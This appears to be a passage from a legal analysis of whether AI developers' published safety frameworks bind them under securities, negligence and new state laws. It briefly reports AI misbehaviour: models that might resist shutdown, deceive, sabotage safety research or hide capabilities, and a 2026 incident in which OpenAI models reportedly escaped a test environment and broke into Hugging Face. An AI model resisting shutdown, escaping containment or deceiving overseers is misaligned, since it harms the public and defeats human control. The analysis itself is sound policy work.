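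The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. It must file a registration statement (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in that document without proving that the company knew about it or, usually, that they relied on it. Congress gave listed companies some protection for predictions that come with proper warnings, but excluded initial public offerings from that protection.

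In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion. A developer that skipped tests readers would assume it had run could be liable for writing "we believe our models are safe to release", even if its executives believed it.

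### Codes of ethics and safety records

Investors have repeatedly sued companies for breaking their own codes of ethics, and they have usually lost. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders sued after HP's chief executive resigned over breaches of the company's standards of conduct. HP had publicised those standards heavily after an earlier scandal in which its investigators spied on directors and journalists. A federal appeals court held that a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational", because it sets out how people ought to behave and doesn't imply that they always do. If it did, the court thought, almost any wrongdoing at a company could become securities fraud.

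*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) had a similar result. The health insurer had described its commitment to integrity in a code of ethics, and told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Regulators later found serious failures and temporarily stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers. Another appeals court called the language about ethics "a textbook example of puffery" and found the statements about compliance too general for investors to rely on, especially since Cigna had also warned that the rules were complicated and changing.

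In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had told investors that safety came first, a statement that by itself might have been too vague to sue over. But it had also published figures for how often its workers lost time to injuries, and claimed that its record was better than the industry average. Investors sued, alleging that the figures were false and that the company had concealed serious safety violations. In 2012 a federal judge allowed the case to go ahead. The company that had bought Massey later agreed to settle it for $265 million, so no jury decided whether Massey had committed fraud.

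A safety framework contains both kinds of statement. "We are committed to developing AI responsibly" is similar to the language in Cigna's code. A statement that a model failed to help novices in a laboratory trial is closer to Massey's injury figures, since it is either true or false and might well matter to investors. Rules such as "we will not deploy a High model without adequate safeguards" are harder to classify. A developer would call this rule aspirational, and could point out that Anthropic describes its own policy as a "voluntary framework". But HP was writing about the honesty of thousands of employees it couldn't constantly monitor, whereas a few executives decide whether to release a model. A reasonable investor would therefore be more inclined to believe the developer's commitment.

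### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The filing contains many more warnings than promises. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warnings that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist being shut down, and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard properly. These warnings would help Anthropic if an investor sued, because the investor could hardly claim to have thought the business was safe.

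However, warnings don't excuse a false statement of fact, and the filing makes claims about what Anthropic does now. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company described strict guardrails and "trusted access" programmes designed to block misuse. If those programmes had not existed when the offering took place, investors would have had a straightforward claim under section 11. The claim would be weaker if the programmes existed but worked badly, because a programme can be designed to block misuse and still fail to do so.

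Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If it came out that the filing had misdescribed a safety programme, and the price fell to $60, investors who had bought at $83 and still held their shares could claim up to $23 a share. If that applied to every share in the offering, the total would be about $22.5 billion, a thousand times what Google paid in 2012. Anthropic could reduce the amount by showing that something else had caused part of the fall.

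The filing was more guarded about slowing down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded much firmer on the day the shares began trading, when he wrote "to state it unequivocally" that the company "will pace the training and deployment of AI systems". He said it would take as long as it needed to be confident that the systems were safe and under human control. Hindustan Times reproduced his message in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

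Amodei's message was not part of the registration statement, so an investor would probably have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and prove that he knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. That would be difficult, because the test he set was the company's own confidence, and a company under pressure can quickly become confident. But a lawyer would struggle to dismiss "unequivocally" as puffery. If internal records showed that Anthropic had already decided to release models whether or not it was confident in them, the message could be good evidence of fraud.

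OpenAI would face the same rules if it sold shares to the public. Rule 10b-5 already covers what it tells its private investors.

### Promising less

These laws all require a company to be truthful about what it does, but they generally don't require it to do any particular thing. The café can take down its sign, Google could have left the advertising body, and a developer that finds a test inconvenient can delete the sentence about it before the next launch.

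There are some limits on a company's freedom to weaken its commitments. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading courses, for loosening its privacy policy and applying the new version to data it had collected under the old one. By analogy, a developer might have to treat customers who signed up under an old safety framework more carefully than new ones. But the case would not stop it from offering weaker terms to later customers.

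The law on codes of ethics gives companies another reason to keep their commitments vague. HP and Cigna won because their statements contained little that anyone could check, whereas Massey had published figures. A cautious lawyer who read those cases might well replace "we test every model" with "we take a rigorous approach to testing".

It's hard to tell whether fear of lawsuits has already led a company to drop a safety commitment. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical commentary, points out that Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause when it filed to go public. But the company gave other reasons for the change, and the order of events is weak evidence that it was worried about lawsuits.

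Liability also helps careful companies by making their claims more believable. If false claims went unpunished, a careless developer could copy a careful one's framework word for word, and customers couldn't tell the two developers apart. Liability makes this copying risky, but adds little risk for a developer that runs the tests it says it runs.

The risk is greater for a company that makes an ambitious promise about the future, such as to build safeguards that nobody has yet invented, because it may be sincere and still fail. The company can protect itself without being vague by publishing a dated account of which tests it ran on which model, labelling its goals as goals, and promptly admitting when it misses one. Such an admission may be embarrassing, but it is not deceptive. Anthropic promptly made one about its late round of tests in 2024.

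A developer that publishes nothing about safety is probably less likely to be held liable under these laws than one that publishes a detailed framework and breaks it once. Silence can sometimes mislead, since the FTC holds that anyone who sells a product implies that it is fit for its purpose. But a chatbot can be fit for writing emails and still be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist.

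## Negligence law: undertakings and the standard of care

A developer that publishes nothing about safety can't be liable for false statements about it, but it can still be liable in negligence if it carelessly injures someone. A voluntary commitment occasionally gives a company a duty of care it would not otherwise have had. More often, it helps a court decide how careful a company that already had a duty should have been.

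### The four parts of negligence

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove four things:

1. Duty: the defendant had to take reasonable care to avoid harming people in her position.
2. Breach: the defendant took less care than that.
3. Causation: the lack of care caused what happened to her.
4. Harm: she suffered an injury or loss of a sort the law compensates.

A plumber who fits a pipe badly has been careless, but the neighbour downstairs can't recover damages from him if the pipe never leaks, or if the water that ruined her ceiling came through the roof.

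Everyone in the United States has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). A company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have never dealt with the company. This duty is the nearest thing in law to the prior duty that the White House invoked in 2023.

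The general duty of care mostly concerns dangers that people create themselves. American law rarely requires anyone to protect a stranger from other dangers, so a passer-by can usually watch someone drown without being liable. The rule about undertakings is an exception.

### When an offer of protection creates a duty

American courts often take this rule from sections 323 and 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of the law on injuries. Section 324A deals with someone who undertakes to provide a service to another person, and who should recognise that a third person needs the service for protection. If she fails to take reasonable care and the third person suffers physical harm as a result, she is liable if at least one of these is also true:

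- her carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- she had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the third person;
- the harm happened because the other person or the third person relied on her.

Suppose a firm agrees to inspect the lifts in a block of flats, so the landlord stops inspecting them himself. If the firm skips a visit and a lift falls, an injured tenant can sue the firm, even though she had no contract with it and may never have heard of it. Section 323 sets out a similar rule for the person who receives the service, and requires either increased risk or reliance.

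The Illinois Supreme Court's *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011) shows that announcing a plan to protect people may not create a legal duty to carry it out. Jeffrey and Sara Hutsell told their son that they would not tolerate underage drinking at his party and would keep watch. According to the lawsuit, they then saw guests drinking and did nothing. Daniel Bell, who was 18, drank at the party, drove away and died when his car hit a tree.

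The court held that Daniel's mother had no case, and wrote that making the Hutsells liable would be "punishing people for thinking out loud". The Hutsells had told only their son about their plan and had taken no step to stop the drinking, and no guest had relied on what they said. Daniel would have been in the same danger if they had said nothing.

The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which two brothers took charge of a 16-year-old girl who lost consciousness after drinking at their home. They checked on her periodically but allegedly stopped others from calling for help, and she died the next day. Her mother could sue because the brothers had taken complete control of the girl's care.

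Someone who has started to help can normally stop, unless she has left the other person worse off. Her duty also covers only what she undertook to do.

### Does publishing a safety framework count?

Publishing a framework probably does not by itself create a duty under these sections. A Kansas court has called an undertaking to provide services to another the "threshold requirement" of section 324A, and a developer that tests its own models is mainly running its own business. Most people a model might harm have not relied on the framework. It is also hard to show that breaking the framework increased the risk, because the developer might have released the same model with the same safeguards even if it had never published one.

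The case is stronger if the framework leads another company to drop a precaution. Suppose a cloud provider sells access to a developer's model and plans to filter out requests for help with cyberattacks, but drops the plan because the developer assures the provider that it already runs such a filter. If the developer then switches its filter off, a victim of a later attack could argue that the cloud provider had relied on the developer. The victim would not need to have read the framework, a requirement that defeats most claims based on contracts or promises.

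Outside auditors might be more exposed to liability under section 324A than developers are, because auditors clearly provide a service to someone else. The California Court of Appeal has considered when a safety consultant owes a duty to its client's workers. The auditors that AI companies agreed to hire under the 2026 accord are in a similar position, although a court might hesitate to hold an auditor liable to everyone a model could harm.

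### Vedanta's claims about its copper mine

In a British case, the court gave more weight to what a company published about itself. In *Vedanta v Lungowe*, 1,826 people from poor farming communities in Zambia sued over pollution from the Nchanga copper mine, which they said had been poisoning their drinking and irrigation water since 2005. The mine belonged to a Zambian company whose parent, Vedanta, was British. A parent company isn't liable for a subsidiary's negligence merely because it owns the subsidiary, so the villagers had to show that Vedanta itself owed them a duty. They relied partly on its published reports, in which Vedanta said it set environmental standards for its subsidiaries and enforced them by training and monitoring.

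In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. Cambridge University Press' *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (2019), a commentary by a barrister who represented two organisations that intervened, quotes the main passage. Lord Briggs wrote that a parent company may become responsible to outsiders by claiming in its publications to supervise its subsidiaries, "even if it does not in fact do so". Its failure to act could then be "the abdication of a responsibility which it has publicly undertaken". He thought Vedanta's publications were enough on their own to make the villagers' case arguable.

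The UK Supreme Court decided only that the claim against Vedanta was arguable. Its summary of *Vedanta Resources PLC and another v Lungowe and others* (2019) describes the appeal as a procedural one about whether English courts could hear the case, and says that Zambian law would determine how much involvement in the mine was enough for liability. The companies settled in 2021 without admitting liability, so no court decided whether Vedanta had owed the villagers a duty. The law firm Freshfields, in *Lungowe v Vedanta*, cautioned against reading too much into Lord Briggs' comments.

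Vedanta's description of the control it was already exercising over a mine was decent evidence that it had that control. The Hutsells had said what they were going to do, and a parent's remark to his son about a party is poor evidence that he took charge of it.

*Vedanta* is more relevant when another company does the harm, because OpenAI's control of its own models can be shown without reports like Vedanta's. Anthropic's 2023 promise to impose safety measures on its distributors by contract is fairly close to the situation in *Vedanta*, but a developer's claim to monitor all its business customers for dangerous uses would be closer. The developer could avoid this legal risk by claiming less. The commentary warns that some parent companies might respond to *Vedanta* by not setting group-wide standards at all.

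### Radios on tugboats

Once a court has found a duty, it must decide what reasonable care required, and it often looks at what others in the same business do. The classic American case on the limits of that approach is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage in Delaware in fair weather. A gale blew up the next day, and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast warnings, but neither tug received them, because the only radio receivers on board, the masters' own, weren't working. Four other tows had heard a forecast and taken shelter.

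Only one tug line had supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand held that the general practice was no excuse, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A good receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and the master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the later forecast. Hand wrote that when some owners had thought radios necessary, a court could say that "they were right, and the others too slack".

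Hand later expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would reduce the risk without eliminating it, P is the reduction in probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million loss from 2% to 1%. It reduces the expected loss by $5 million, which is more than it costs, so leaving it out would be careless.

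Nobody knows the probability of harm (P) from an advanced AI model with much confidence. Other developers' conduct provides some evidence, because a safeguard that several competitors already use is probably affordable, and they presumably thought the danger was real.

### What this means for a company that never signed

Van der Merwe and his co-authors write that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a practice that begins as a voluntary commitment can therefore become the best practice by which courts judge a whole industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, claims that, for this reason, voluntary standards already have legal force in the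 United States. This slightly overstates their effect, because a court can consider a standard and reject it.

DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework when researchers assessed the industry in 2025. If it released a model without testing whether the model could help with biological weapons, and somebody used the model to make one, the victims' lawyers could point to the other developers that run such tests. Not having signed the commitments would not help DeepSeek, because the other companies' frameworks are evidence of what a careful developer does, even though they don't bind it.

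Most published frameworks include capability thresholds, so a lawyer could make a good argument that a careful developer tests for dangerous capabilities. It would be harder to establish where a careful developer sets its thresholds, because the companies disagree.

Negligence law can require a precaution even without a convention in the philosophers' sense, which is a rule that most of a group follow partly because others do. Hand faulted tug owners for not having radios even though only one tug line supplied them. A court could therefore hold it against Anthropic's competitors that they lacked a cheap and effective safeguard, even if only Anthropic used it. If every developer dropped a safeguard to keep up with the rest, a court could still find all of them careless.

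### The Dutch case against Shell

A court can also interpret a general duty using standards that a company never adopted. Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, sued Shell under article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, which covers breaches of society's unwritten rules as well as breaches of statute. *Milieudefensie v Shell*, an account by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, reports that the claimants wanted the court to interpret this standard in the light of the Paris Agreement on climate change, climate science and the European Convention on Human Rights, among other things.

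In 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its group's net carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The court relied partly on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are "soft law", meaning standards that aren't legally binding. Shell had said it supported the principles, but the court thought they were so widely accepted that it didn't matter whether Shell had committed itself to them.

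The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order. According to *No reduction order for Shell on appeal*, by the law firm Stibbe, the court still held that the unwritten standard of care obliges Shell to reduce its emissions. But the judges could not derive a particular percentage for Shell from the available evidence. They also thought that ordering Shell to reduce the emissions from products it sells might achieve little, because other companies could sell the same fuel instead.

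An AI developer might get a similar result. A court could accept that the developer has to guard against catastrophic misuse but refuse to set a threshold for it, especially while the industry has not agreed on one. The point about other sellers also resembles the developers' argument that holding back a model achieves little if a rival releases an equally dangerous one. But Milieudefensie sought an order about future conduct, whereas an American negligence plaintiff usually seeks compensation for a past injury. In that case, the court has to decide only whether this developer took reasonable care on this occasion.

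### A company's own rules

Most American courts let a jury see the defendant's internal rules, because the rules may show that the company knew about a danger and had a practical way to reduce it. But breaking them is not automatically negligent. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told the jury that Wal-Mart's store manual was evidence of what the company itself recognised as ordinary care. The Supreme Court of Indiana ordered a new trial. The court reasoned that a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does, and that the legal test is what a reasonable person would do, whatever the company believes.

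An AI developer could use the same argument, but it would work better for some rules than others. Anthropic broke its own rule when it finished a round of tests three days late, but few jurors would think it had endangered anyone. A rule against releasing a model until a particular safeguard is working is harder to dismiss as an optional extra. If a company has written that thousands of people could die without the safeguard, it will struggle to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer could release the model without it.

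Amending its framework also protects a developer less in negligence than in contract. Under contract law, deleting a rule usually ends any obligation to follow it. In a negligence case, the old version is still evidence that the developer knew about the danger, and if the developer deleted the rule a week before a launch, a jury may want to know why. The developer will need a good explanation, which it may have if, for example, new tests showed that the safeguard didn't work.

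### A missing safeguard

Suppose a developer's framework requires a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks on industrial equipment. An update breaks the filter just before a launch, and the developer releases the model anyway. A criminal uses the model to break into a factory's control system and wreck machinery worth $4 million. The factory's owner, who has never dealt with the developer, sues.

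| Part of the claim | What the owner has to show | How much the framework helps |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer should have foreseen an attack like this | A lot, because the framework describes the danger |
| Breach | A reasonable developer would have waited for the filter | A fair amount, because the developer itself thought the filter necessary |
| Causation | The filter would probably have prevented the damage | Hardly at all |
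| Harm | The attack damaged the machinery | Not at all |

The developer's best argument on duty is that the criminal who misused its AI was to blame. According to van der Merwe and his co-authors, courts increasingly ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the misuse, and public warnings from AI companies make it harder for a developer to deny this. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings. They might treat developers the same way, and the answer could differ between states.

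Causation is probably the owner's biggest problem. She may never find out which model the criminal used. If she does, the developer can argue that the criminal would have found a way around the filter or got the same help from another model. She could rebut the first argument with records showing that the filter stopped nearly all such requests in testing, but those records would not rebut the second if a model with similar abilities was free to download.

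The owner would probably gain nothing by calling the framework an undertaking, because she hadn't relied on it and the developer already owed her a general duty of care.

If the attack had instead caused $400 billion of damage across the country, the developer could have paid only a fraction of it. Van der Merwe et al. point out that the threat of a lawsuit gives a company no extra reason to prevent losses larger than it could pay, and these include the disasters that frontier safety frameworks mainly address. They conclude that negligence law should supplement regulation and fill the gap until there is enough of it. Gabriel Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that liability deals most directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people.

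### Does this punish careful companies?

In 1898, the Supreme Court of Minnesota refused to let a jury consider a streetcar company's rules for its own employees. It gave what is now the standard objection, that the most cautious companies would be the worst off if their own rules could count against them. If an AI developer wrote down 50 precautions and missed one, a plaintiff could show the jury the document, but would have no such evidence against a developer that wrote none.

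Van der Merwe and his co-authors raise a related worry, that developers may not investigate or document dangers if the records could help someone prove negligence. Ramakrishnan develops the point in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and finds this prospect especially disturbing because society relies so heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

The objection is a good reason not to treat every breach of a company's rules as negligence, which is why the Indiana court's distinction matters, but it is a weaker reason to keep the rules from the jury. A developer with no rules can still be sued, since a court can compare it with competitors that have them, and failing to test a powerful model may itself be careless. A developer with a framework can also use it in its defence, by showing that it identified the danger and took the precautions it had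 planned.

The worry about investigation is more serious, because if nobody looks for a danger, there will be no record of it. Van der Merwe and his co-authors suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, or treat doing so as evidence of care. Another option is strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms however careful it was, so it would gain less by avoiding evidence of its carelessness.

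Ramakrishnan proposes a smaller change for cases in which the model itself misbehaves. If an AI agent did something closely resembling a serious crime, such as emptying a stranger's bank account, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless, so she would depend less on finding an incriminating document. The proposal would not help the factory's owner, who complains that a criminal misused the model.

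### Lawsuits that cite companies' own policies

The first large group of negligence suits over general-purpose models mostly concerns chatbots and suicide, rather than weapons or cyberattacks. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot. She also sued Google, alleging that it had declined to release a chatbot built by some of the same engineers because the chatbot did not meet Google's own safety standards. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered how much Google's standards should count.

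*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, relies more directly on a developer's published rules. The parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to add a history of OpenAI's instructions to its models. They allege that guidelines from 2022 required the chatbot to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024, shortly before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to keep the conversation going and encourage the user to seek help.

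The parents use the earlier rule as evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger and had a safer option. A victim of a cyberattack might use a deleted clause in a safety framework in the same way. OpenAI's change does not prove carelessness, because a company might reasonably think that a flat refusal would leave a suicidal teenager feeling more alone. A jury would have to decide whether OpenAI changed the rule for that reason, and whether the change contributed to the boy's death.

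OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use, which barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's permission and banned bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that the jury should ignore its rules for its models, because its defence relies on its rules for users.

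## State laws that require companies to follow their own frameworks

A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 requires large AI developers to write a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek a penalty from a developer that doesn't, even if nobody gets hurt. In a negligence case, by contrast, a company's own safety rules are only evidence of how careful it should have been.

The law imposes a duty to join, which Marmor thought the rules of a practice could not do. But the developer still writes most of the rules it then has to follow. A comparable traffic law would set no speed limits but require every driver to choose one, paint it on the car and keep to it. A driver doing 70 could then be breaking the law while another doing 85 was obeying it, because the first had chosen a limit of 60 and the second a limit of 90.

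### What California's law requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) built on companies' voluntary frameworks by making them compulsory for the largest companies. In the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public.

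A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting any later fine-tuning. Only "large" frontier developers must have a framework. These are companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

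1. using national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards when tests show such a risk;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using outsiders to assess the risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights;
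8. responding to serious safety incidents;
9. making sure that its staff carry all this out;
10. managing risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The state requires the framework to address single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. To count, an incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes human control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. These disasters can be much smaller than the ones OpenAI's 2025 framework addressed, but the definition seems to exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model step by step, no matter how much damage it does.

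The state left nearly everything else to the company. A developer must describe its approach to thresholds, but it can set them as high as it likes. It must also describe its approach to outside assessment, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the law's final text leaves outside auditors optional.

A large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Whenever it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and any role outsiders played in them.

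The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework. Unlike the FTC, the state doesn't have to show that the statement would matter to a consumer. But a developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the violation's severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. For a company just large enough to need a framework, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act contains no rule for counting violations, so a test that a developer skipped for a month might count as one violation or thirty.

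The penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers have some duties under the act, such as publishing basic information about each new model, but the act sets no penalty for breaching them.

The Attorney General would often learn of a breach only if someone inside the company reported it. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation to the state. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Legislators removed these protections for contractors when they amended the bill.

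### Breaking the framework and changing it

Suppose a developer's framework says it will not release a model until outside biologists have spent two weeks trying to get advice about weapons out of it. A rival is about to launch, so on 1 March the developer releases its new model without this test.

The developer has broken the law because it failed to comply with its own framework. The Attorney General doesn't need to show that the model was dangerous, that anyone had read the framework or that anyone lost money. If the developer's report on the model also claims that the biologists tested it, the developer has probably committed a second violation by making a false statement. Admitting that it skipped the test would avoid the second violation but would not excuse the first.

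Now suppose the developer changes its framework first. On 27 February it replaces the two-week trial with an afternoon of automated questions. It publishes the new version and explains that the trial was slow and that its competitors run nothing similar. On 1 March it releases the same model after completing the shorter test.

This appears to be lawful. The developer did not need anyone's approval for the change, and SB 53 requires it to publish a justification but does not require that justification to be good. The public faces the same model, and nearly the same risk, in both cases. The law requires the developer to have a standard and follow it until the developer changes it, but the developer decides how demanding the standard is.

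This freedom has limits. The new framework still has to cover all ten topics. If the old one required the board to approve changes, as Anthropic's does, a change without that approval would itself break the framework. The explanation also has to be honest. A developer that said the biologists had never found anything, when they had, could be liable for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer that amended the framework only after the release would still have broken the old version.

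The 30-day rule makes the timing less clear. Under a literal reading, the developer could change its framework on 27 February, release the model on 1 March and publish the change at the end of the month. The Attorney General could reply that a company must follow the framework it has published, and that leaving an outdated one on its website is misleading. The text can support either argument. Anthropic's policy doesn't allow this delay.

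SB 53 still restricts a developer more than the law on misleading statements does. Under that law, a company that stops keeping a public commitment can withdraw it without explanation. SB 53 requires a large AI developer to keep a framework published and to give public reasons for any material change. xAI has revised its framework several times without explanation, and could not lawfully make another material change that way.

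### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Before 2026, a company that broke its own framework did not violate SB 53. xAI published its safety policy in August 2025 and, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, violated it almost immediately by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. Drew's report appeared the week California's governor signed SB 53, so xAI faced criticism but no penalty under the law.

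The first public accusation under the new law came about five weeks after it took effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, described the launch as the company's first treated as "High" in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

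OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy in tests. OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant. It also conceded that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and was relying on stand-ins.

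Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, since one of its earlier, less advanced models had already topped rankings for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI's explanation in the safety report might help it less in court than it hoped. If the report only clarified the framework, the court would still have to decide what the framework already meant. If the report changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework with a justification, and a paragraph in a report on one model may not meet that requirement. The legislature also told courts to interpret SB 53 "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which favours the stricter reading of an ambiguous clause.

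OpenAI's good faith could protect it from a claim that it had made a false statement about its compliance, but the good-faith exemption doesn't cover a failure to comply. A company that honestly misread its own framework could therefore still owe a penalty, though probably a smaller one.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reports that the office was also planning to build its own AI expertise. In July, Fortune (2026) reported a further allegation that rogue OpenAI models might mean the company had already crossed its own red lines. Both allegations come from outsiders, and neither has been proven.

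### An incident outside the reporting rules

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident did not trigger any disclosure rule.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without hurting anyone, but only if its behaviour shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Amendments had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the analysis for the California State Assembly.

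In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could break through another organisation's security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, noted that it was unusual for a company to ask for more rules. Such a duty would bind OpenAI's competitors as well as OpenAI, and it would bind OpenAI more firmly than a clause in its own framework because the company couldn't amend a statute.

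### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In March 2026, New York's governor signed a rewritten version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it closely follows SB 53. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

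| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Who needs a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| What the framework must do | Describe how the company "approaches" ten topics | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics | Describe how it "approaches" the same topics |
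| Material changes | Publish with reasons within 30 days | The same | The same |
| False statements about compliance | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protection for safety staff who report breaches | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
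| Who can sue for it | The state Attorney General | The state Attorney General | The state Attorney General |

The developer that skipped the biologists would break all three laws once they were in force, but the one that amended its framework first would probably break none. New York's wording might make the amendment a little harder, because a company has to describe "in detail" how it "handles" a risk, and a sentence about taking the risk seriously would probably not be enough.

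New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the act. The office might use this power to specify how much detail is enough, or to require companies to publish more. The act doesn't expressly allow the office to choose companies' thresholds for them. Large developers will have to file a statement with the office about who owns and runs them, and pay for its work.

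### What an audit adds

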